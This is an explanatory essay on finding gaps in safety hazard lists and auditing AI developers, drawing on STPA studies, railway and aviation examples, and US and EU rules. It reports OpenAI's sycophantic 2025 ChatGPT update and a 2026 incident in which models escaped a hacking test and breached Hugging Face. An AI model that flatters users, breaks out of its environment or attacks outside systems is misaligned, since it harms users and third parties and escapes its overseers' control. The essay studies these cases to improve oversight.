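| STECA, a relative of STPA for early designs | Who is responsible for what, according to published documents | The documents name somebody who can widen the agent's deployment, but nobody who can restrict it |
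| STPA | Control actions and feedback | A correct command can come too late to help |
| FRAM, the functional resonance analysis method | Ordinary variation in daily work | Routine shortcuts can gradually weaken a safeguard |

Carlucci and colleagues say that different analysts would plausibly produce different hazard lists from the same sources. Their own list has eight hazards, and the list Mylius used for a similar agent has 18. That doesn't mean they missed ten, because several of Mylius's hazards are different ways for the agent to leak data, which another analyst could reasonably merge into one. Mylius also concentrated on the loss of intellectual property, while Carlucci and colleagues also considered people losing control of the company's code and computers. Counting omissions requires matching the two lists item by item, which takes some judgement.

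### Comparing lists with accidents

Accidents are a better check because they don't depend on a second team noticing the danger. But the analysts must not know about the accidents beforehand, since a cause is much easier to find when you already know it.

Thomas ran a comparison like this in 2020. Separate teams of professionals applied STPA, fault trees and FMEA to a real cooling system, including its automation and operators. The system had already had serious incidents, but none of the teams knew about them. According to Thomas and Van Houdt, only the STPA team found the design flaws behind the incidents. Those flaws included automation that behaved dangerously in certain situations and faulty procedures for the operators. This is good evidence that a competent team can miss a serious hazard, but it comes from one comparison on one system, and Thomas co-wrote the STPA handbook.

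The 2024 evaluation was larger, with about 20 experts from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the European and Brazilian regulators, the UN's aviation agency and NASA. They learned STPA and applied it to aircraft systems that regulators had already approved. Another team collected records of what had gone wrong with those systems in service, and the experts saw the records only after finishing their analyses.

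vanHoudt and Thomas (2025), in *Regulator Evaluations of STPA in Aviation*, give the example of a system that shuts down an engine if it gets stuck at high thrust on the ground. It must never do this in flight, but the experts found three ways in which it could shut down both engines at the wrong time:

1. Two failures combine and have an effect that nobody would expect.
2. A single failure affects several software systems at once.
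3. Three systems interact without any failure, when a pilot moves the thrust levers faster than usual under certain conditions.

Aircraft with this kind of system had lost both engines in 2016 and again in 2018. The first event caused only delays. After the second, the aircraft was stuck on the runway because the crew couldn't restart the engines, and the mechanics found no broken part. vanHoudt and Thomas say the flaws behind both events exactly match the ones the experts found.

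An engine maker's 2014 STPA is arguably even better evidence, because it came before both events. It covered an equivalent system that engineers had already designed, reviewed and flown for two years. Thomas and Van Houdt report that the analysis revealed 30 more causes of unsafe behaviour, and that the later shutdowns happened in the way it had predicted.

Matches like these show that the standard analyses missed something important, but they don't give a miss rate for STPA. A team that lists hundreds of scenarios is more likely to match an accident than a team that lists ten. A fair score would therefore also count the scenarios that turned out to be impossible, and every accident in the records, including those that matched nothing on the list. If the organisers picked systems because they had caused trouble, the results would also exaggerate how often STPA finds a fatal flaw in an ordinary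 system.

The experts in the evaluation also gave their opinions. For example, 69% thought that STPA would have caught the problems with the Boeing 737 MAX more reliably than current methods, 6% disagreed, and the rest didn't answer. This is much weaker evidence, because by then everyone knew why the two 737 MAX aircraft had crashed.

There is probably some publication bias too. Thomas and Van Houdt list 60 evaluations and uses, which are overwhelmingly favourable and mostly come from workshops devoted to STPA. A company that tried the method and found nothing would have little reason to give a talk there. But a company that found an embarrassing flaw might also stay quiet, since some of the regulators' experts said that industry has little incentive to report such findings. It's hard to know which effect is larger.

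### Google's experience with STPA

Google is a useful case because it runs a lot of software and records its outages. *The Evolution of SRE at Google* (Falzone and Treynor Sloss, 2024) describes an analysis of a program that manages quotas on how much computing power Google's internal services may use. If a service regularly uses less than its quota, the program reduces the quota.

The unsafe control action is that the program reduces a quota below what the service needs. The analysts then asked how this could happen and noticed that the program relied on a complicated calculation of current use. If the calculation gave too low a figure, the program would work as designed and still set the quota too low for the service.

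In 2021, the program received a wrong figure for a critical service and scheduled a large cut. As a mitigation, it waited several weeks so that somebody could intervene, but the delay was useless because nobody received a warning. The cut went ahead and caused a significant outage.

Falzone and Treynor Sloss don't make clear whether the analysts already knew about this outage. If they did, the scenario would have been much easier to find. The same doubt applies to the Google pilot that Mylius cites, in which several past incidents were judged preventable. An engineer who knows why a service went down can easily overestimate the chance that a colleague would have predicted the outage.

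The later analyses depend less on hindsight. Falzone and Treynor Sloss say that each took only weeks of engineers' time and that together they revealed hundreds of scenarios, which Google could deal with before they caused an outage. Klein (2025) says in *Mapping a Better Future with STPA* that his team at Google has prevented major incidents by using STPA during design. They may well be right, but nobody can observe an outage that didn't happen. Google could measure what its analyses miss by keeping a dated copy of each hazard list and checking every later outage against it.

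The results may also depend on a few specialists. Holthaus says in *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google* that only about half of the people who signed up for the first three-day workshop attended, and that most participants never ran STPA on their own systems. Thomas and Van Houdt warn that teams without an experienced leader have limited success. So a list that beginners write after a short course could have more gaps than the published examples suggest.

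### Was the hazard on the list?

Even a complete list wouldn't prevent every accident. Testers might skip a listed hazard or test it badly, or staff might later switch off the mitigation. Public reports on three cases give some idea of which of these happened.

In March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road at night. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that the car's software detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. The software labelled her at different times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and each time the label changed, it ignored her earlier movements when predicting her path.

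The NTSB found that the design didn't allow for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Anyone at Uber would have listed "the car hits a pedestrian" as a hazard, so the omission was in the contexts considered for that hazard. The train-door model had a similar omission, since it had no value for a passenger in the gap between train and platform. One staged crossing with a bicycle might have revealed Uber's omission, but testers who worked only from the listed contexts would have had no reason to stage one.

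Uber had also weakened a mitigation for a danger it knew about. The person in the driver's seat was supposed to take over if the software failed, but she was looking at her phone, which company rules forbade. Uber had a camera facing the driver but rarely checked the recordings, and a few months earlier it had stopped sending a second employee along in the car. The NTSB blamed the driver's inattention and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing causes. This case therefore involved both an unlisted context and a listed hazard with a bad mitigation.

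On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT too eager to please. It flattered users, encouraged their anger and supported impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later and explained what happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

OpenAI had discussed sycophancy before, but none of the tests that decided whether to release the update measured it, so this was fairly clearly a known hazard that nobody tested. The update did well on the standard evaluations, and users in a small trial seemed to like it, perhaps because it flattered them. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. Hazard-driven adequacy would have blocked the release if someone had added sycophancy to the list of hazards.

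In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities when the models escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The general hazard was already known. Booth (2026) reports in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that observers saw the breach as the first real instance of something researchers had long worried about.

The response to the warnings was a large part of the problem. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI found that the behaviour had first appeared in its research environment more than two months before the breach. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June and the staff on call decided they didn't need to stop the evaluation. In its technical report, OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

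Mylius's published hazard analysis of a research agent had come close to this in 2025, when it listed slow shutdown as a hazard. The same hazard could have been listed for the test environment, and a drill might then have shown whether the staff on call would recognise a real emergency.

Some mitigations were also missing. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the models were running with reduced safeguards. The Western Journal's *OpenAI Program Escaped, Went on Hacking Spree, Exposed Other Company’s Confidential Info* quotes the technical report on a monitoring system that OpenAI introduced later. OpenAI estimates that this system, had it been running, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach, but it made that estimate knowing what to look for.

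Part of the scenario may have been new. OpenAI calls it the first known case of a group of agents attacking somebody without permission, and Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* reports that the company found its earlier safety assumptions too weak. Outsiders can't say whether OpenAI's hazard list for the test, if there was one, included several agents acting together. But the alert on 27 June suggests that a better response to a known danger could have prevented or at least limited the breach.

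These cases became famous, so they aren't a representative sample and don't show that two accidents in three involve a listed hazard. They do suggest that it matters which level of the list has the gap. In all three, people could have named the overall danger in advance, but they missed a particular context or lacked a test or a working response.

### Estimating how many hazards are missing

The railway can't wait for an accident to find out how many hazards its list misses. If two teams have analysed the same system separately, the railway can estimate the number with capture-recapture, a method biologists use to work out roughly how many fish are in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them, put them back, and later catch a second batch. If 70% of the second batch have marks, the first catch probably included about 70% of the fish in the lake.

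Suppose team A lists 40 hazards for the train doors and team B lists 35, with 28 on both lists. Team B found 28 of team A's 40 hazards, or 70%. If it also found 70% of all the hazards there are, then its 35 hazards are 70% of the total, and the total N is about

N ≈ 40 × 35 / 28 = 50

Together the teams found 40 + 35 − 28 = 47 different hazards, so about three are missing from both lists.

Three is only an estimate, even if the method's assumptions hold. The usual approximation gives a 95% range of about 46 to 54 for the total. Since the teams have found 47, zero to about seven could be missing.

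The estimate also depends on how carefully the railway matches the two lists. Team A might write "door closes on a late passenger" and team B "close command based on an old reading" for the same hazard. If the railway misses four such pairs, it will count 24 shared hazards instead of 28. The estimated total then rises to about 58, the combined list appears to have 51 entries, and about seven hazards seem to be missing instead of three. If the railway matches entries that describe different hazards, the estimate will be too low.

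The 2017 comparison of STPA and FHA could have produced an estimate of the gap if it had given the size of both lists and their overlap. Its percentages cover only what FHA missed.

### When both teams overlook the same things

The calculation assumes that team B is equally likely to find a hazard whether or not team A found it. This is rarely true, because some hazards are obvious and others are hard for anyone to see. Suppose there are really 60 hazards, of which 40 are easy to find and 20 are hard:

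| | Total | Team A finds | Team B finds | Both find | Neither finds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy hazards | 40 | 36 | 30 | 27 | 1 |
| Hard hazards | 20 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 12 |
| All hazards | 60 | 40 | 35 | 28 | 13 |

Within each row, the teams work independently. For example, team A finds 90% of all the easy hazards and 90% of the 30 easy hazards on team B's list. But the totals in the bottom row are still 40, 35 and 28, so the railway would still estimate that three hazards are missing when 13 are.

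The general formula shows why. Let a and b be the average chances that team A and team B find a hazard, and let c be the covariance of those chances, which is positive if the hazards that are hard for one team tend to be hard for the other. With N hazards in total, the estimate will come out at about

N / (1 + c/(ab))

In the example, c/(ab) is 0.2, so the estimate is 60/1.2 = 50. If the teams' blind spots were unrelated, c would be zero and the estimate would be right on average.

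Both teams may miss the same hazards. If neither team's model of the train includes emergencies, neither will list the fire in the tunnel, however carefully they work. If the railway added 20 such hazards to the table, the true total would be 80, but the estimate would still be 50. These hazards don't change the length of either list or the size of the overlap, so no formula based on those three numbers can detect them.

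It is therefore safer to treat the estimate of three missing hazards as a minimum. The railway can make the estimate more realistic by choosing teams that are likely to have different blind spots. One team could use STPA and the other FMEA, or one could consist of engineers and the other of drivers and station staff. Two teams that learned STPA from the same teacher and worked from the same diagram would probably find many of the same hazards, which would make their lists look more complete than they are. The same could happen if both teams use the same language model, which is plausible because Mylius suggests that language models could take over more of the analysis.

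The estimate can also be far too high when the teams have different strengths. If one team looks only at the motors and the other only at the software, they will find few of the same hazards, even if each list is nearly complete for its part of the system. Both teams should therefore analyse the whole system, even if they use different methods.

Capture-recapture also estimates only how many hazards are missing, not how dangerous they are. Three that cause bruises matter much less than one that kills a carriage full of passengers. U, the rate of harm from hazards that aren't on the list, depends on their number, how often each one arises and how severe the harm is.

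### Surprises among incidents

Incidents can provide some of that information. Suppose the railway has 200 reports of problems with the doors, mostly near misses, from 100,000 hours of service. Its staff sort them into 20 types, and the new types appear like this:

| Reports | 1–50 | 51–100 | 101–150 | 151–200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New types | 12 | 5 | 2 | 1 |

The number of new types per batch fell, so the railway has probably seen most of the types that occur regularly. If every batch had contained five new types, the total would still be 20, but the railway should then expect to find many more types.

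Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed a method for estimating the chance that the next report will describe a new type of incident. Suppose six of the 20 types have occurred exactly once. A report picked at random from the 200 then has a 6/200 chance of being the only one of its type, and so of describing a type that doesn't appear in the other 199. The chance that the next report will describe a new type is therefore also about 6/200, or 3%. At two reports per 1,000 hours, the railway can expect about six incidents of new types per 100,000 hours.

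Some of those new types may already be on the hazard list because an analyst predicted them. To estimate how often unlisted hazards cause incidents, the railway counts only the types that weren't on its original list. If four of the six weren't on it, the estimate is four per 100,000 hours.

Unlike Kaplan and Garrick's method, this one still counts a surprise after the railway has listed it, because one surprise is evidence that there are others. But if the railway fixes each problem after its first occurrence, even common types of problem will occur only once and the estimated rate will be too high, though a cautious regulator might not mind an overestimate.

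A bigger weakness is that near misses are mostly minor, and the worst hazards may be too rare to appear among 200 reports. The four expected incidents per 100,000 hours might all be jammed bags, or one might be the fire. The railway still needs an analysis to judge how severe an unfamiliar kind of incident could be.

For AI systems, the record of incidents also goes out of date whenever a model gains a new ability or tool. Companies can restart the count after each major change, but they will have few reports right after the change, when they need them most.

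The count also depends on how people classify incidents. Hugging Face disclosed the breach of its systems on 16 July 2026, but OpenAI did not find evidence that its own agents were responsible until four days later, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first understood the incident mainly as a security problem and later concluded that misaligned behaviour by its models had caused it. The incident may have been the first attack by a company's own agents during a test, but it would have joined a long list of similar incidents if it had been classified as a security breach.

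## How could an outsider audit the hazard list?

When a developer checks its own hazard list, it decides which entries on two lists match and which incidents count as surprises, and it has a reason to prefer answers that make the list look complete. An outside auditor has less reason to prefer those answers, but also knows less about the system and usually sees only what the developer agrees to show.

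An auditor who repeats the railway's door tests finds out whether the results are right. To find out about the fire in the tunnel, the auditor has to examine how the railway wrote its list. Here are six ways to do that:

| Step | What it can reveal | What it can't reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Trace hazards to tests and back | Untested hazards, and safeguards that no listed hazard explains | Hazards that left no trace in the list, the tests or the design |
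| Compare the system model with the real deployment | Missing controllers and false assumptions | Conditions too rare to show up |
| Have a second team write its own list | Hazards the developer overlooked | Hazards both teams overlook |
| Compare the list with incident records | Hazards that have already caused trouble | Hazards that haven't caused trouble yet |
| Hold back some known hazards | Whether the developer can find them without help | How well it finds hazards that nobody knows about |
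| Review what makes the developer reopen the list | Changes that nobody analysed | Whether each review was thorough |

### Tracing hazards to tests and back

For each hazard on the list, the auditor looks for a test that exercised it and a log showing that the mitigation worked. The auditor then traces each test and safeguard back to the hazard it addresses. This second step is easy to skip, but it can reveal hazards missing from the list. Suppose a train has a handle that lets passengers force the doors open, but no hazard on the list explains why. Somebody must have thought about passengers needing to escape, perhaps in an older analysis, and the hazard never reached the current list.

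An auditor can check a random sample of the test records instead of rechecking every test. If 59 randomly chosen records all agree with the logs, the zero-failure formula gives 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of the records are wrong. The auditor has to choose the sample, because the developer could pick 59 accurate ones. Asking for every dated version of the list also helps, because the latest version won't show which hazards the developer has deleted.

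### Checking the system model

Next, the auditor compares the control structure diagram with trains in service. The diagram may show only the door controller sending commands to the motors, but mechanics can also open the doors from a laptop. The analysts may have assumed that trains stop only at platforms, but the service log records 31 stops in tunnels last month. For an AI agent, the auditor can compare the tools in the diagram with the permissions on the agent's account.

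An audit of the hazard list works best when the analysts wrote down each assumption and a way to check it. An auditor who rides one train for a week is very unlikely to see an emergency that happens once in 20,000 hours, but the logs of the whole fleet may well contain one.

### A second list, written blind

The second team should hand in a dated list before anyone shows it the developer's. It can start from manuals, interviews with drivers and a visit to the depot, but it shouldn't start from the developer's control diagram, because it would then miss whatever the diagram leaves out. The people who trace hazards to tests have to read the developer's list, so the auditor needs a separate group to write the second one.

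Suppose the second team finds seven hazards that aren't on the railway's list. The railway might reply that an interlock already prevents two of them, but prevented hazards still belong on the list. It might also say that a third hazard is already listed under another name, which could well be true. Someone from neither team should settle such disputes, especially if the auditor wants to use the lists for a capture-recapture estimate.

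If the second team finds nothing new, the railway's list may be complete, or the team may have missed hazards. The number of the railway's hazards that the team found on its own helps to tell which. A team that found only 10 of the railway's 40 would probably also miss most of the hazards the railway had left out, so its failure to add any is weak evidence that the list is complete.

### Incidents and held-back hazards

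For each incident, the auditor looks up the version of the list in force that day. If the hazard wasn't listed, the list had a gap. If it was, the auditor checks whether the tests exercised it and whether the mitigation was still switched on. The incident records should include those of other operators, so that the audit can also find gaps that haven't yet led to an incident for this operator.

By now the auditor might know of 12 hazards that the list lacks. If the auditor reveals all 12, the railway can add them, but nobody learns whether it would have found a thirteenth. The auditor could instead reveal six, ask the railway to redo its analysis, and see how many of the other six it finds. If the railway adds only the six revealed hazards, it has extended its list without improving its method.

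Six is a small sample, because a method that misses 39% of such hazards would still have about a 5% chance of finding all six. Ruling out a miss rate of 5% takes 59 held-back hazards, more than most auditors will have for one system. An auditor who works with several railways could build up a stock, but could use each hazard only once per railway.

The auditor can't leave passengers in danger for the sake of the experiment, so this step should happen before the trains enter service. If the trains are already running, the auditor should immediately reveal any hazard that no temporary safeguard covers.

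### Reopening the list

To check whether the list keeps up with the system, the auditor compares the record of changes with the history of the list. If a railway changed the door software, the sensors or the timetable 12 times last year but reopened the list after only three changes, somebody should explain why it wasn't reopened after the other nine. Those who maintain the list should also reopen it after a near miss or a broken assumption and, for an AI agent, when the agent gains a new tool or ability.

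A developer can review its hazard list without thinking hard. If every review ends in "no change", the auditor should read a few of them and ask what would have led to a change.

### What public documents reveal about AI companies

An outsider with no access can still do part of the second step. Carlucci and colleagues did this with STECA, the relative of STPA that they used to examine who is responsible for what. They combined published safety frameworks, risk reports, model descriptions and enacted laws into one account of how a typical AI company controls its internal coding agents. They then turned the account into a table of 21 control relationships, listing for each one who acts, what the action is, what it acts on, and how the controller finds out what happened.

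The analysis produced about 50 points on which the account was incomplete or inconsistent. Four of the 21 control actions have no named executor:

- deciding which sensitive resources a model may reach, and keeping that policy up to date
- assessing catastrophic risk from internal use and writing the regular summaries that California requires
- pausing or restricting a model when confidence in it drops
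- reporting safety incidents to the regulator.

The documents also describe four mechanisms that enforce rules on the agents, such as limits on which commands they may run, but don't identify who writes the rules. They let a senior safety officer allow a temporary deployment before a full audit is complete, but don't specify what the officer is told about the result.

A company may have given each of these jobs to somebody without publishing the name, and Carlucci and colleagues don't claim otherwise. They also assume that companies follow universal industry practices even where the documents don't mention them, so the 50 points don't include such trivial omissions.

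In a second pass, they compared what the account requires with research on how such companies work, press investigations and whistleblower statements. They judged whether the evidence supported each requirement, contradicted it, or left outsiders unable to tell. Each requirement that outsiders couldn't judge became a request for disclosure. For example, an auditor might ask who has the power to restrict a model, what evidence that person needs before using it, and how they would learn that the restriction had worked. These questions are more useful than a general request for transparency because the company can answer them in a paragraph and the auditor can check the answer.

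Because the account combines documents from several companies, it can hide gaps. If one company names a responsible person and another doesn't, the combined version may still contain a name. Readers also can't tell which company has which of the 50 gaps. Still, it's striking that none of the documents named anyone for four such basic jobs.

The study also couldn't compare the companies' hazard lists with its own. Mylius has asked companies to publish how they look for hazards. Until they do, outsiders can't examine a company's list, though they can examine the organisation that should produce it.

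### NASA's independent reviewers

NASA has much more experience with this sort of audit. It founded its Independent Verification and Validation programme in 1993, partly because of recommendations that followed the *Challenger* accident. The programme's analysts ask whether a mission's software does what it should, whether it does anything it shouldn't, and how it responds under adverse conditions. Answering the last two questions requires some idea of the hazards.

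The analysts are independent because they didn't build the software, they choose what to examine and report, and the project they are examining doesn't control their budget. NASA's software rules require the project to give them the documents, source code and data they need, including hazard analyses. The project has to respond to the problems they report and track each one until it is closed.

An AI auditor would probably have much less than this, but the programme has limits too. NASA requires it only for certain projects, mainly the largest and those that carry people, and the analysts concentrate on the software that seems riskiest. They mostly work from the project's own documents, so what they do is closer to tracing and checking the model than to writing a blind second list. They can report a danger, but they can't stop a launch on their own authority.

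An auditor's work also depends on which parts of the system the audit includes. In 1999, NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter because ground software calculated the effect of thruster firings in pound-seconds, while the navigation software expected newton-seconds. The board that investigated the loss found it unclear whether anyone had independently verified the ground software. Even excellent reviewers could have missed the error if they had examined only the software on the spacecraft. Similarly, an auditor who examines only an AI model may miss a hazard in the monitoring tools or the staff rota.

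### Independent review in the car industry

Independent review of the hazard analysis is routine in the car industry. Under ISO 26262, the industry's standard for hazards caused by malfunctioning car electronics, engineers rate each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the situation comes up, and how easily the driver could keep control. The rating determines how strict much of the later work has to be.

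Someone from another department or company has to review the hazard analysis, and the reviewer must be independent of the responsible department in management, resources and authority over the product's release. The required independence is the same whatever the rating, whereas for many later documents it depends on the rating. This makes sense because a mistake in the hazard analysis could itself produce a rating that is too low.

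But the reviewer judges a finished document and doesn't have to write a second hazard list. The reviewer can be a colleague from another department of the same carmaker, who may have learned from the same past projects as the engineers who wrote the analysis.

UL 4600, a 2020 American standard for autonomous vehicles, also requires an independent assessment. It contains long lists of prompts about things developers tend to forget, though the people who write the prompts can forget things too. A prompt about emergencies would have helped a reviewer of the train doors more than another careful reading of the four-variable model.

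### California and the EU

An AI company can refuse most of the six steps unless a law or an agreement gives the auditor access. Four recent arrangements give outsiders some access, but none gives them access comparable to NASA's.

California's SB 53 mostly requires companies to publish information. According to the copy in AGORA, an online collection of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), large developers must publish a framework that describes how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks and what criteria, if any, would make them update it. By the time they release a new model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and say to what extent outside evaluators were involved.

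The law doesn't require an audit. An earlier version would have required audits starting in 2030, a delay meant to give the small auditing industry time to grow, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's analysis of the bill. Those audits would have checked only whether a company followed its own safety protocols.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes SB 53 as trusting companies to design their own risk practices while government bodies verify their claims. A state official can verify every claim in a company's framework without learning about a hazard the framework omits, though the approach seems reasonable if companies know the technology best. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2025) makes the stronger objection that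 the law sets no minimum standard, so a company could comply by publishing that it does essentially nothing about these risks because it considers them unimportant.

The EU comes closest to asking for a hazard list. Companies can use the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. A company that signs the code agrees to compile a list of systemic risks, taking into account incidents and near misses involving its own and similar models. The company must also include several risks that the code specifies, and then develop scenarios for each risk. The number and detail of the scenarios must be "appropriate", which leaves plenty of room for disagreement.

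The code also requires a company to reconsider its framework at least every 12 months after a model's release. The company must do this sooner if it has reason to think the framework has become inadequate, for example because of a near miss, a weakened safeguard or a new ability. Every update needs a version number, a date and an explanation. An auditor could compare these records with the dates of incidents and new releases.

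The EU's AI Office receives the framework without redactions within five business days of its confirmation, so at least one outsider can see how the company says it looks for risks. But the framework only has to describe that process in general terms. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that companies repeat the assessment until the risk is acceptable "across all identified risks". As with hazard-driven adequacy, a company can meet that condition with an incomplete list of risks.

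The code gives other outsiders a narrower job. DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, says the final version requires independent external evaluation in most cases. According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the outsiders evaluate the model, and a company can claim an exemption if its model is similarly safe to one already shown to comply, or if it can't find a qualified evaluator. NPR reports that the AI Act itself only recommends outside evaluators. These accounts are compatible because companies don't have to sign the code.

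### Illinois and the White House accord

In 2026, Illinois became the first US state to require independent audits of large AI developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). From 2028, each developer must hire an auditor every year. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* aptly calls these compliance audits. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's requirements on frameworks and disclosure, explains any important deviations, and assesses the developer's internal controls.

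The auditor can see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer published. These would probably include the hazard list, if the developer has one. The auditor also assesses internal controls, including whether the developer has appointed senior staff and given them enough authority, and so could find out who, if anyone, may restrict an agent.

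But the act doesn't require a structured hazard analysis, and the auditor doesn't have to say whether the developer has missed a hazard. The act's definition of catastrophic risk also covers only a few kinds of danger, and only when a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. It wouldn't cover door software that skips the second check of the doorway.

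A developer can make the audit more useful by committing in its published framework to an STPA and a blind second list. The act requires developers to follow their own frameworks, so the auditor would have to check that the developer did both. The developer could later withdraw the commitment, but would have to publish the change and a justification within 30 days.

California and Illinois both require reports of critical incidents, but these reports wouldn't help an auditor much in comparing incidents with the hazard list. An incident generally counts only if someone dies or gets hurt, a catastrophe happens, or a model deceives its developer in a way that materially raises the risk of a catastrophe. Most near misses don't meet this definition, so an auditor who wants them needs the company's internal records.

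The White House accord of September 2026 goes a little further than the laws in one respect, because it has an outside auditor assess "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended" (quoted in *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, The Western Journal, 2026). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards.

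The words "as intended" are a problem for anyone looking for missing hazards. A door controller that keeps the doors shut in a burning train is operating as intended if its designers never thought about fires. An auditor could go beyond the wording and ask whether the intentions were good enough, but nothing in the accord obliges a company to cooperate. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the document doesn't establish a common auditor or specify a single testing method. The companies plan to meet regularly to develop standards, which could still include a review of the hazard list.

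| Arrangement | What outsiders check | Does it reach the hazard list? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Published frameworks and summaries | Only if the company publishes the list |
| EU code of practice | The AI Office sees the framework, and outside evaluators test the model | Partly: companies must compile a list of risks, but the evaluators' job is to test the model |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Compliance and internal controls | The auditor can probably read it, but doesn't have to judge whether it is complete |
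| White House accord | Whether safeguards work as intended | Not required |

### Secrecy and security

A company has good reasons not to publish its full hazard list. A loss scenario describes how a safeguard could fail, which could help an attacker. Carlucci and colleagues propose two levels of disclosure for operational data, such as how long staff take to respond to alerts. The public would see totals or redacted figures, while a designated auditor would see everything in confidence. Hazard lists could work in much the same way. A company could publish its losses and main hazards, its method, the number of scenarios and the date of the last review, and keep the scenarios confidential.

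Security rules can make the audit harder. In Illinois, a developer may make auditors read materials on its premises and restrict note-taking and copying. An auditor could still trace a few hazards to their tests, but matching two lists of 40 entries without notes would be very hard. The second team could bring its own list to the developer's office, do the matching there, and take away only a record of the differences.

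Someone also has to see those differences. In Illinois, the developer redacts the audit report before the public and the state authorities receive it. The developer has to describe the type of redaction and the reason for it, as far as security allows. But if the auditor finds a serious hazard missing from the list, the published report might show little more than that a paragraph was redacted. It would be better if at least one official could always read the full text.

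Governments can also keep their review methods secret. In a September 2026 letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), a coalition asked President Trump to release the voluntary framework the federal government uses to review advanced AI systems. If the framework stays confidential, outsiders can't tell whether federal reviewers look at how a company finds hazards or only at how its model performs.

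### Time and cost

Dave Kasten of Palisade Research told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a model's release. Google's STPA pilot took two engineers five months of part-time work, so a second team couldn't write a good list in two weeks.

The second team can start its analysis before the new model is finished, because the monitoring system, the permissions, the staff who respond to alerts and the procedure for shutting an agent down mostly exist already. It can analyse these during the year and add what is new shortly before release. A yearly audit like the one in Illinois would suit this fairly well, but the tests of the mitigations still have to use the final model.

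Tracing a random sample of tests takes days, and so does comparing the dates of past changes with the history of the list. A second hazard analysis is much more expensive, so an auditor with a small budget might limit it to one catastrophic loss. The audit would then miss hazards that lead only to other losses, and the auditor should state this in the report so that nobody mistakes the audit for a review of the whole list.

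### Who pays the auditor, and whom the auditor knows

The Illinois act forbids an auditor and a developer from having a financial interest in each other, and payment can't depend on the audit's results. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, who may hope to be hired again next year. NASA avoids much of this problem by not letting the project control its analysts' budget. A state could do something similar by charging developers a fee and assigning the auditors itself.

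An auditor's other business with a developer can also create a conflict of interest. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture would work inside the company with access similar to that of employees. According to NPR, Accenture has a separate arrangement with Anthropic to promote its AI tools to businesses. The press releases about the evaluation didn't mention the possible conflict. The definitions in the Illinois act don't include "financial interest", so it isn't clear whether such an arrangement would disqualify an auditor there.

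Nonprofit evaluators have conflicts of interest too. METR, which tests what advanced models can do, takes no payment from AI companies but has disclosed that access to unreleased models and free computing power gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them. It has also disclosed that some of its staff have close personal relationships with people at the companies, and that it shares a building with some of their employees. An evaluator that needs access to the next model may hesitate to report that a company left an embarrassing hazard off its list.

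Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies have all the bargaining power. He thinks the law should require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be. A legal right of access would also help outsiders audit the hazard list, since an auditor who doesn't depend on the company's goodwill has less to lose by reporting a gap.

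### Auditors who think like the developer

An honest auditor with full access can still miss the same hazards as the developer, because both may have read the same papers and worried about the same threats. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked on nuclear safety and AI evaluation, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have encountered the people they assess. The field has only a few dozen organisations worldwide.

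Using the same software as the developer can have a similar effect. Carlucci and colleagues used one language model to generate possible loss scenarios and another instance to group them, and they warn that this can skew which scenarios analysts consider. An auditor who uses a language model to look for hazards should at least choose a different one from the developer's.

Finding hazards doesn't always require the same expertise as testing a model. Two of that study's three lead authors were independent researchers, and they found gaps in the companies' published controls without access to internal documents. An audit team could combine someone who knows how the models work with an aviation safety engineer, a staff member who answers alerts at night, and someone from an organisation that uses the system. In the train door example, a driver who has never heard of STPA may be more likely than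 a second safety engineer to ask what happens in a fire.
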